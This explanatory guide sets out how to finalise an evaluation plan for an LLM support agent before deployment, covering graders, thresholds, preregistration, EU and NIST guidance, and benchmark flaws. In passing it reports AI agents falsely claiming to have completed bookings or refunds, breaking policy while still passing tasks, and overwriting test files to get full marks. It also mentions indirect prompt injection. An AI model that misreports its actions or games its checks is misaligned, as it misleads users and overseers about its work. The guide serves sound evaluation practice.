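# How to finalise an evaluation plan for an LLM agent before deployment

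## What is an evaluation plan for an agent, and what does it mean to finalise it?

An evaluation plan for a large language model (LLM) agent is a document, written before release, that sets out which tests a team will run, how it will grade them and which results would allow the release. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs the actions the model selects. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can look up an order, change a booking or pay out money, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Finalising the plan means fixing its contents before anyone sees the results of the final test run.

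A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle its support chat. The agent has four tools, which look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund of up to $100, and hand the conversation to a member of staff. The shop's rules require an identity check before any refund, and a handover for any request above the limit or outside the written refund policy.

### Why agents need their own kind of test

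*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. If the shop measured only how well its model writes apologies, it would not learn whether the agent refunds the right order. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a consensus in its international network that testers should evaluate whole systems, though members have not settled how.

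An agent takes many steps, so an early mistake can affect later steps. Unlike a chatbot, it also acts on real systems, so the mistake can outlast the conversation. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an LLM travel agent reported progress on a booking page without taking the page snapshot that would have supported the report. The agent then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

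Agents are harder to test than ordinary software. Software testers usually have a specification to test against, whereas many of the tasks people give to AI systems have no single right answer, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval*. Agents are also less likely than conventional programs to behave the same way when given the same input. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems with identical settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always select its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), because the hardware and software that serve the model introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went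 on to quite different solutions.

The total score hides much of this. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that operate websites, where two runs can have nearly the same total but different results on a meaningful fraction of tasks. Those figures come from coding and web agents, and a support agent's would differ. But the shop should expect that some customers' refunds would work on Monday and fail on Tuesday, even when the weekly average stays the same.

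### The vocabulary, and why "your refund is done" is not the outcome

The usual terms follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI company published in January 2026.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A test case with fixed inputs and a written criterion for success | A customer wants a refund for a $40 kettle that arrived broken |
| Trial | One attempt by the agent at one task | One complete conversation about the kettle |
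| Transcript | The full record of a trial: messages, tool calls and results | The chat, the order lookup, the identity check and the refund request |
| Outcome | The state of the environment when the trial ends | Whether the payments database holds a $40 refund for that order |
| Grader | The code, model or person that decides whether a trial met a criterion | A script that queries the payments database |
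| Scaffold | The software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs its actions | The program that connects the model to the order system |
| Evaluation harness | The infrastructure that runs the tests, records every step and applies the graders | A test copy of the shop with simulated customers |

Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which can be confused with the testers' evaluation harness. Only the scaffold is deployed with the agent.

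The distinction between transcript and outcome matters most in practice. If the agent's last message reads "your refund is done", that sentence is part of the transcript. The outcome is whether the refund exists. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the two differ, using 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service from eight families of models. In the airline and retail tasks, a little under half of all failed runs ended with the agent claiming an action that did not match the records. Since about 22% of the retail runs failed, roughly one retail conversation in ten ended with a false confirmation. The share varied widely by model, from 13% to 79% of failures, and the models are now about a year old, so the shop can't use the study's figures for its own agent. It can still use the study's method, which is to grade the database and ignore the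 agent's account of what it did.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, false claims fell to 3% of failures. The customer's ability to check might explain the drop, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed it.

A correct outcome isn't sufficient either. If an agent refunds the right amount to the right card without checking who is asking, the shop would want to know. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task. The violations included breaches of policy and false statements about what the policy was. A language model did most of that grading, so the exact shares depend on how good a grader it was, but even 27% would be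 a lot. Anthropic's sample task, a support refund, tests both the outcome and the procedure. One grader checks that the refund went through, and another checks that the transcript contains an identity check and a refund of no more than $100.

### Tests that explore and tests that guard

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. A capability test measures what an agent can do. Its pass rate should start low, because tasks the agent already handles leave the team nothing to improve. A regression test covers what the agent is already supposed to handle. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so that any drop signals that a change broke something. As the agent improves, tasks can move from capability tests to regression tests.

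For the shop, the broken kettle case belongs in the regression set. A customer with two overlapping orders, one of them partly refunded and paid for with a gift card, might start out as a capability test. The plan has to label each case as a regression or capability test, because a score of 60% may be encouraging on hard new cases but rules out a release on routine refunds. Averaging the two sets would make the score impossible to interpret.

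### The five parts of the shop's plan

The shop has written 200 golden tasks, which are vetted test cases with fixed inputs, a known acceptable result and a written pass criterion. These tasks are one of the plan's five parts, and the other four cover what ordinary cases would miss.

- On the golden tasks, the agent has to reach the right outcome within the shop's rules, and do so reliably when the shop repeats the trial.
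- In the adversarial tests, it has to keep to those rules while someone tries to extract money or another customer's data, including through instructions hidden in text the agent reads.
- For calibration, its stated confidence has to match its record, so that of the cases it marks as 90% certain, about 90% turn out to be right.
- For fairness, it has to treat customers alike when they differ only in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.
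- For latency and cost, it has to answer quickly enough that customers stay in the chat, at a price per case the shop can afford.

### What finalising fixes

A final plan names the exact system version, the test sets, the graders, the number of runs, the thresholds and the decision rule.

The "system version" includes the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions and the settings. The shop has to record all of these and treat a change to any of them as a new system. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. After staff repaired faulty grading and ambiguous task descriptions and moved to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The graders need the same care. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a template for researchers, requires them to commit in advance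 to the prompt and model version of any language model that does the grading, and to a rule for malformed or refused responses. Dropping, retrying or failing those responses can change the score, and it is easy to choose whichever option helps once the results are in.

The team lists every task in the test sets and says which ones it withheld from the people tuning the agent. It also states how many trials each task gets and when a crashed trial may be repeated.

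Earlier runs are a reasonable basis for setting thresholds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first running the current production system on the same cases and using its performance as the baseline. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a case study of one application, preliminary runs succeeded about 92–95% of the time, and the team then set its minimum at 80%. A margin that wide will stop a badly broken build but let through an agent whose success rate has dropped by ten percentage points.

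The decision rule uses the thresholds to determine whether the agent is released, held or rejected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion, which is also a useful check on a decision rule. If nobody can name a result that would stop the launch, the tests have no bearing on the decision.

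### Why a threshold chosen afterwards is weak evidence

Suppose the shop decides before testing to require 180 passes on the 200 golden tasks, with one trial each. An agent whose true success rate is 85% would reach 180 only about 3% of the time, so a pass is decent evidence that the agent is better than that. Now suppose the team instead runs the test first, sees 172, and agrees that 170 was always a sensible minimum. If the score had been 163, someone would have argued for 160. Almost any agent would pass a test like that, so a pass provides almost no information. A launch date and a plausible argument for excluding five awkward tasks are enough to cause this, even if everyone is honest.

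Picking the best of several versions inflates the score in a similar way. If the shop tests ten prompts on 200 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 90%, the best of the ten scores will average about 93% by chance, assuming the scores are independent. Real variants tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) discusses the case of Meta, which tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform and released the best one. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants require as strict a correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

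Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the problem on mathematics and law questions, using eleven models and automated prompt tuning. When the winning prompt was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a reference that accounts for selection. Part of that gap arises because the reference blends several good prompts, whereas most teams would pick one. A gap of a few points can reverse a decision. For example, one model's score appeared to rise from 19.6% with its default prompt to 21.4% with the winning prompt, but its score after tuning was 19.3% by the reference, slightly below the default.

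Scientists call it p-hacking when someone adjusts an analysis until the desired result appears. Their main defence is preregistration, in which researchers lodge a time-stamped plan before they collect data. Carro and colleagues adapt the practice to AI testing, and their version can stay private, so the shop could give a dated copy to someone outside the project. However, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration works because the data do not exist yet, and anyone with access to a released model can generate the data in an afternoon, look at them, and then write the plan. They propose that researchers commit to running the analysis on a model that has not come out yet. When they tried this on two questions with known answers, about 73% of the configurations that produced a false result on one model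 failed to produce it on the next.

The shop can't wait for the next model, but it can set aside a holdout, a set of test cases that nobody tuning the agent has seen or run. A holdout gives independent confirmation only once. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, fixed its dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt on record. After the formal dataset was revealed, its cases could no longer serve as fresh evidence for a later version tuned on them.

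A finalised plan can still change. The CORE-Bench repairs came after a disappointing score, but they were right because the original grader had marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The best way to avoid such faults is to read transcripts from a pilot run and fix the graders before finalising the plan. If a fault turns up later, Carro and colleagues allow departures from the plan as long as the evaluators document and explain them, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a changed threshold as a new version of the policy, with a new baseline where necessary. The shop's team would then write a dated second version of the plan, keep both sets of scores on file, and replace any tasks it had used to fix the agent with new ones.

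## What do standards and laws ask of such a plan?

The law requires very little of what the shop has put in its plan. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires metrics and thresholds to be set before testing, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and a refund agent probably isn't one. The US standards agency and an international network of government institutes offer more detailed guidance, but all of it is voluntary and much of it is still in draft.

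### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose.

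On a natural reading, "prior defined" rules out a threshold chosen after the results are in. "Probabilistic" allows for the fact that no such system is right every time, so a provider can commit to a rate, such as the correct outcome in at least 95% of cases. The Act does not specify that rate, the number of test cases or the statistical confidence required. A provider could therefore choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to defend the threshold as appropriate and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

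Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand faults, inconsistencies and outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The Article's examples of such attempts include poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model err. It doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, but the wording seems broad enough to cover it. The shop's golden tasks and adversarial tests thus have rough counterparts in Article 15, but the shop's limits on latency and cost are purely business decisions.

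The high-risk class covers AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. Refunding customers is not on the list. But if the shop later let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. The plan should therefore state the agent's intended use, so that someone notices when a new feature changes the legal position. Whatever the agent's risk class, the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and anti-discrimination law still applies.

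The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The original dates would already cover a credit-scoring agent in December 2026, while the proposed ones would give its provider up to another year. The team should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act, and assume the duties apply until it has done so.

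### NIST's draft practices for benchmark tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. It is a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists companies that deploy AI among the draft's intended readers and includes agents in its scope. The draft's practices fall into three stages.

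**Objectives and benchmark choice.** Evaluators start by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. For the shop, the objective could be to "decide whether the agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval"; "check the agent's quality" would be too vague. They then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A public customer-service benchmark would be a proxy because its refund policy isn't the shop's. Automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, so they are much better suited to checking whether a refund reached the database than to judging whether an apology sounded sincere.

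**Running the evaluation.** The evaluators design a protocol, including the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts and the scoring. It should allow fair comparison between systems, resemble real use and control costs. Smith reports that the draft treats the choice about internet access as especially important, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The shop's agent needs the order system but not the open web, so the test copy of the shop can leave out web access. Evaluators also track their runs and debug the evaluation.

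**Analysis and reporting.** Evaluators report a margin of uncertainty with each score, consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and limit their claims to what they tested. If the agent passed 184 of the 200 golden tasks, the shop could report a success rate of 92%, give or take about four percentage points, on the kinds of refund cases it wrote. This result would not support a claim that the agent is ready for customer support in general. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for such results.

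No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The NIST centre responsible for it doesn't include one in its news list, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's latest draft on 24 November, but that draft is instead about how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

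### The complaint that the draft neglects reliability

Researchers at Princeton University argued in March 2026 that the draft concentrates on capability and gives too little weight to reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) divides reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or behaving the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions;
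- robustness, or coping with reworded requests, changed data formats and failing tools;
- predictability, or recognising when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or keeping the harm small when it does fail.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but failed when someone rephrased the request. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

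The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and the newest of the models are about a year old, so current agents may do better. But their central argument doesn't depend on the trend. Suppose agents A and B each pass 90% of their trials on the shop's 200 tasks, so that a single run gives them about the same score. Agent A fails the same 20 tasks every time. Staff can read those 20 transcripts, discover that they all involve gift cards, and send gift-card refunds to a person. Agent B fails each task at random, one time in ten. Over five trials it would pass only about 118 of the 200 tasks every time, and staff would have no particular category of request to send to a person instead.

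The draft does include the number of trials per task among the protocol settings, as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it mentions worst-case behaviour as a possible focus for high-stakes assessments. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, and used five per task themselves. They also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone. Their approach suits the shop better, because its agent pays refunds without a person approving each one.

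When NIST released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish comments, and it does not appear to have answered this one publicly.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations ask NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit part of setting objectives, because a well-run evaluation can still miss a harm that nobody decided to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's own test of language models that recommend homes to buyers. Manual checks in that test caught invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also found that a provider may withdraw the model used as a judge, which breaks the evaluation. If the shop uses a judge model, its plan should state how the team would replace it and recheck the scores.

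### What the international network advised, and what it left out

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network, according to the AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests on other organisations' models.

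Much of the advice applies to the shop. Evaluators should begin with small runs to catch bugs, repeat each task, keep complete logs, and compare any automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also counts preregistration as best practice. Its version goes further than a dated plan, because evaluators draft and approve the report of results before they start work on the model, so they must decide early what each possible result would mean.

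Its advice on splitting the data fits the shop less well. It recommends keeping a few items for exploration, using 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and saving 20–30% for the final score. With 200 golden tasks, that would leave the shop 40 to 60 for the final run. A 90% pass rate on so few tasks has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, too wide to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. The shop would do better to write extra tasks for tuning than to shrink its final set.

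Agent evaluations are outside the document's scope. Many of its practices apply to them, but agents raise further questions about reliability, the design of the scaffold and the isolated environment the agent runs in. The Network considers that other publications cover these questions in more depth, and it recommends several, including AI 800-2 and the Princeton team's paper on agent reliability. AI 800-2 alone may not be enough, because the Princeton team found the draft's coverage of reliability too thin.

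The Network also excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, even where software can automate it. It gives no specific reason, but it explains generally that new evaluators will probably run automated capability tests first and that it may cover other kinds later. It also excludes writing new tests and interpreting results. The shop therefore has to look elsewhere for help with its golden tasks, adversarial tests and release decision.

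### A framework for designing the whole assessment

NIST has also worked on the broader question of how an organisation should decide what to test. It calls the field TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a possible international standard, treats testing as one method of evaluation, with a specified and repeatable procedure. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the shop's agent correctly hands every refund request above $100 to staff, it passes verification on that rule. It would still fail validation if most requests were for $120, because staff would be handling most of them. NIST intended to submit the eventual draft to the committees that write voluntary ISO/IEC standards, and did not expect it to prescribe particular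 test methods.

A second draft, AI 200-2, offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the draft in August, and the comment period closed on 6 October. The method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools that supply data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

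In the shop, an Event might be a day of simulated refund conversations, and a Tool might be the script that queries the payments database. The Blocks might be correct refunds, resistance to fraud and waiting time. One Event can supply several Blocks. If the team sets up the measurements before the run, it can record from the same conversation whether the refund was right, how long the customer waited and how much the model calls cost.

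## What makes a golden task valid, and what counts as passing it?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited public benchmarks and found many of the tasks broken. Their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. A refund task would fail this condition if the order were missing from the test database, because no agent could pass. The second is outcome validity, which means that a passing grade indicates success. The refund task would lack this if the grader only searched the agent's last message for the word "refunded".

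The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline and retail customer service) | On 38% of the airline tasks the right response is to change nothing | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
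| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section (operating a computer) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of the 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | The grader looked for an attack command in a log without checking that it ran | Success rate 32.5 points too high |

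The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, so they don't show that published scores were inflated by that much. Even so, the empty replies on τ-bench scored higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The other three figures describe errors in the scores of real agents.

### What bad answer keys did to two benchmarks

τ-bench is the closest public relative of the shop's own tests. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked its tasks by hand. One answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, although the written policy required a different option. Another gave a passenger a $150 certificate that the policy did not allow. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks. The instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In one, the customer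 asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file, but the key accepts only one of them.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the Princeton team's paper, credits this group with finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and uses only the other 26 in its own analysis. Agents' confidence matched their results better on those 26, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

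The errors also changed which model looked best. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last with 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, followed by Claude at 72.1% and Qwen at 58.5%. Some of the rise may come from clearer instructions that made the tasks easier, and the scores are noisy because they come from three runs of 50 tasks. The maintainers added corrected task sets in March 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench*.

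Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after changes to the scaffold and the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account from December 2025, reports that changing the scaffold raised the score to 78% and repairing the grading added the other 17 points. The maintainers found faults in nine tasks. They regraded eight by hand and removed one because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The scaffold accounted for about two thirds of the 53-point rise, so attributing the whole rise to grading error overstates the effect of the grading.

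The maintainers ran each task three times to check it when they built the benchmark. But the best agents at the time scored around 20%, and many grading faults stayed hidden until an agent was good enough to reach a right answer by an unexpected route. The shop therefore has reason to recheck old tasks whenever it adopts a stronger model. It should read some passing transcripts as well as the failures, because a team that investigates only failures will raise the score by correcting unfair ones but miss the undeserved passes.

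Human review also misses many errors. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 of them. BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile published their own corrections, but these left 47 of the 68 tasks unchanged.

### Building a task

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and support queue, and prioritising the ones that affect users most. The shop's agent hasn't launched, so the team would sample chats that its staff handled and complaints about refunds that went wrong, and remove the customers' personal details. The team should record where each task came from. A set with many past failures is probably harder than an ordinary day's traffic, so its pass rate doesn't predict the success rate in use.

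A task's specification should let the agent work out everything the grader checks from what it can see or ask. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks that asked agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. In customer support, real customers are vague and a good agent asks questions. "Refund my order" is therefore a fair opening message from someone with two orders, as long as the simulated customer has instructions on which order to name when asked. Otherwise, the result depends on what the simulator makes up.

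The author then writes a reference solution, a known way of completing the task that passes every grader. This shows that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one right answer. The shop has to run the solution in its own test environment. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that the solutions failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. The fault may lie in the environment rather than the tasks, but either way those tests were useless there. According to Anthropic, if a strong model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

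A grader that accepts everything would also accept the reference solution, so the task author needs to test it on wrong answers too. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a software deployment benchmark, releases a task only if the reference solution passes and three lazy submissions fail: one that changes nothing, one that copies the specification into the answer, and a generic stub. Most of its tasks also have a second working solution, to check that the grader doesn't require the first one's approach. *DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on document editing, reports that its graders caught 174 of 180 errors planted in the output of 36 tasks. For a refund task, the team could edit a correct final database to show $4 instead of $40, the wrong card, or two refunds, and confirm that each version fails. The team can also plant errors in the grader itself. *VerifierBench* (2026) screens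 its tasks partly by breaking their graders on purpose, for example by removing a required check, and keeps only tasks where the damage shows up.

Some of the shop's tasks should end with no refund, including requests the agent must decline and requests it must hand to staff. Anthropic learned from a web-search feature that testing only cases where the agent should search may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. On τ-bench, empty replies passed tasks that should end with no refund or other change. Its successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem, and *Veritas* counts 24 airline tasks there whose reference solution makes no change to the database. The shop can guard against this by requiring a positive action, such as creating a handover ticket that names the right order and reason. It can also pair each task with a similar one that should end in a refund, so that an agent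 that refuses every request fails the second task. For example, the agent must hand the case to staff if a $140 coffee machine arrives broken, but must give a refund if a $40 kettle does.

Finally, two experts should independently reach the same verdict. The shop can give two senior support staff the task, the policy and a few sample transcripts, including a borderline one, and ask each to mark the transcripts. Suppose the kettle worked for a week and then cracked. If one expert marks a refund as correct and the other doesn't, the refund policy is unclear, and the shop has to settle it before testing. Staff often find such gaps in the rules when they write tests.

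### One complete task

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting database | Customer 311, Dana Reyes. Order 5081, delivered 3 March: a kettle at $40 and a mug at $12, paid with the card ending 4417. Order 5079, delivered 20 February: a toaster at $65. No refunds or handovers. The test clock reads 6 March. |
| Policy | The shop refunds items that arrive damaged, in full and to the original card, if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. |
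| User request | "My kettle came cracked. I'd like my money back." |
| Simulated customer's instructions | Give the order number and identity details when asked. Decline a replacement or store credit. |
| Required final state | One new refund of $40.00 for the kettle in order 5081, to the card ending 4417. No other change to orders, refunds or handovers. |
| Forbidden actions | Calling the refund tool before the identity check succeeds. Calling it for more than $100, even if the payments system blocks the call. Opening another customer's order. |
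| Pass criterion | The final state matches and the transcript contains no forbidden action. |

The task includes a fixed clock because the 30 days would otherwise run out, making the task impossible in April. The evaluation harness also has to restore the database before every trial, or the second trial would start with the kettle already refunded.

The required state follows three checks from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It should include every end state that counts as success, cover records the agent had no reason to touch, and be detailed enough that a trivial change can't match it. Dana declines store credit so that only one end state is right. An agent that also refunds the mug fails under the line about other changes. The task doesn't specify whether the agent looks up the order or checks identity first, how many questions it asks, or how it phrases the reply.

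### All-or-nothing, weighted and partial scores

With an all-or-nothing score, a trial passes only if it meets every criterion. With a weighted score, each criterion is worth points and the trial needs a minimum total to pass. Partial credit records how far the agent got. Ding and colleagues use a gated version, in which the agent gets no credit for later stages if it failed an earlier one.

Suppose finding the right order is worth 0.2, checking identity 0.3 and paying the correct refund 0.5, with a pass mark of 0.7.

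| What the agent did | All-or-nothing | Weighted | Gated partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the order, checked identity, refunded $40 | Pass | 1.0, pass | 1.0 |
| Found the order, checked identity, never refunded | Fail | 0.5, fail | 0.5 |
| Found the order, refunded $40 with no identity check | Fail | 0.7, pass | 0.2 |

The bottom row shows the problem with weights. The agent paid someone it had not identified, but it still passed because points from the other criteria made up for the error. A higher pass mark would fix this example, but the team would have to check every task for such combinations.

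The shop should count only full passes towards release and use partial scores to find the stage where failed trials stopped. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a team that is still improving the agent, but it is a poor basis for a release. On FDE-Bench, the three lazy strategies solved none of the tasks and still earned average partial scores between 0.22 and 0.44. The shop's agent could likewise average 0.44 without any customer getting a refund.

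### Grading the result or the path

All-or-nothing scoring makes the choice of criteria matter more, since any one of them can fail a trial. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. It says it is usually better to grade what the agent produced. The τ-bench audit supports this advice, having found an answer key that accepted only one order for changing a flight, a passenger and the baggage, although the policy allowed several. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection to evaluators that compare each run with one reference path. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes τ-bench's main alternative as comparing the final state with a target state, so that any route to the target counts.

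Grading the result instead of the path doesn't fully solve the problem, because the task's author can also fail to foresee a valid result. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution. The customer would be pleased, but the airline might want the loophole closed, so whether this should count as a success depends on whose interests the grader puts first.

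Cao and colleagues make the case for checking the path an agent takes to its result. They call a correct result reached by breaking the rules "corrupt success". They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. A trial that passed the benchmark also had to pass six checks. Four covered whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two covered whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The retail results below include pass^4, the probability that all four trials of a task succeed.

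| Model | Success rate | With the six checks | pass^4 | With the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi on results alone but lower once procedure counts. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, which is not ideal. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them, so false alarms were rare, but this check can't show how many violations the judge missed. They also acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious, so an unanswered question disqualifies a trial just as an unauthorised refund does.

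If the shop checked every written rule, it would fail even more agents that had done the job. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks transcripts against them. In the paper's worked example, an airline agent correctly cancels two duplicate bookings, but the tool flags nine problems. Four are matters of style, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Another four are messages that combined text with a tool call, against the instructions. The last is that the agent didn't look the bookings up again afterwards, a step from a plan that the tool itself had generated.

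A short list of forbidden actions is a reasonable compromise because it fails only the approaches the task's author deliberately ruled out. A required sequence would also fail any approach the author didn't think of. Anthropic's position is compatible with this, since its sample refund task requires an identity check. However, that sample lists only the calls that must appear, so it would apparently pass an agent that issued the refund before checking identity. The kettle task prevents this by forbidding a refund until the check succeeds.

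It seems natural to start the list with actions that change records. Cuadron and colleagues found that for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. But the benchmark defines success largely by the final database, so write actions were bound to matter more. A read can still break a rule without changing the final database, which is why the kettle task also forbids opening another customer's order.

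Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the airline violations suggests that the kettle task's two conditions would have caught only a minority of the corrupt successes. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's, and a short list of forbidden tool calls would cover only some of those. Between 54% and 69% of violations, depending on the model, were false statements about the policy, the data or what the agent had done. A list of forbidden tool calls can't detect these, so it would miss an agent that refunds the $40 correctly and then tells Dana that she had only seven days to complain.

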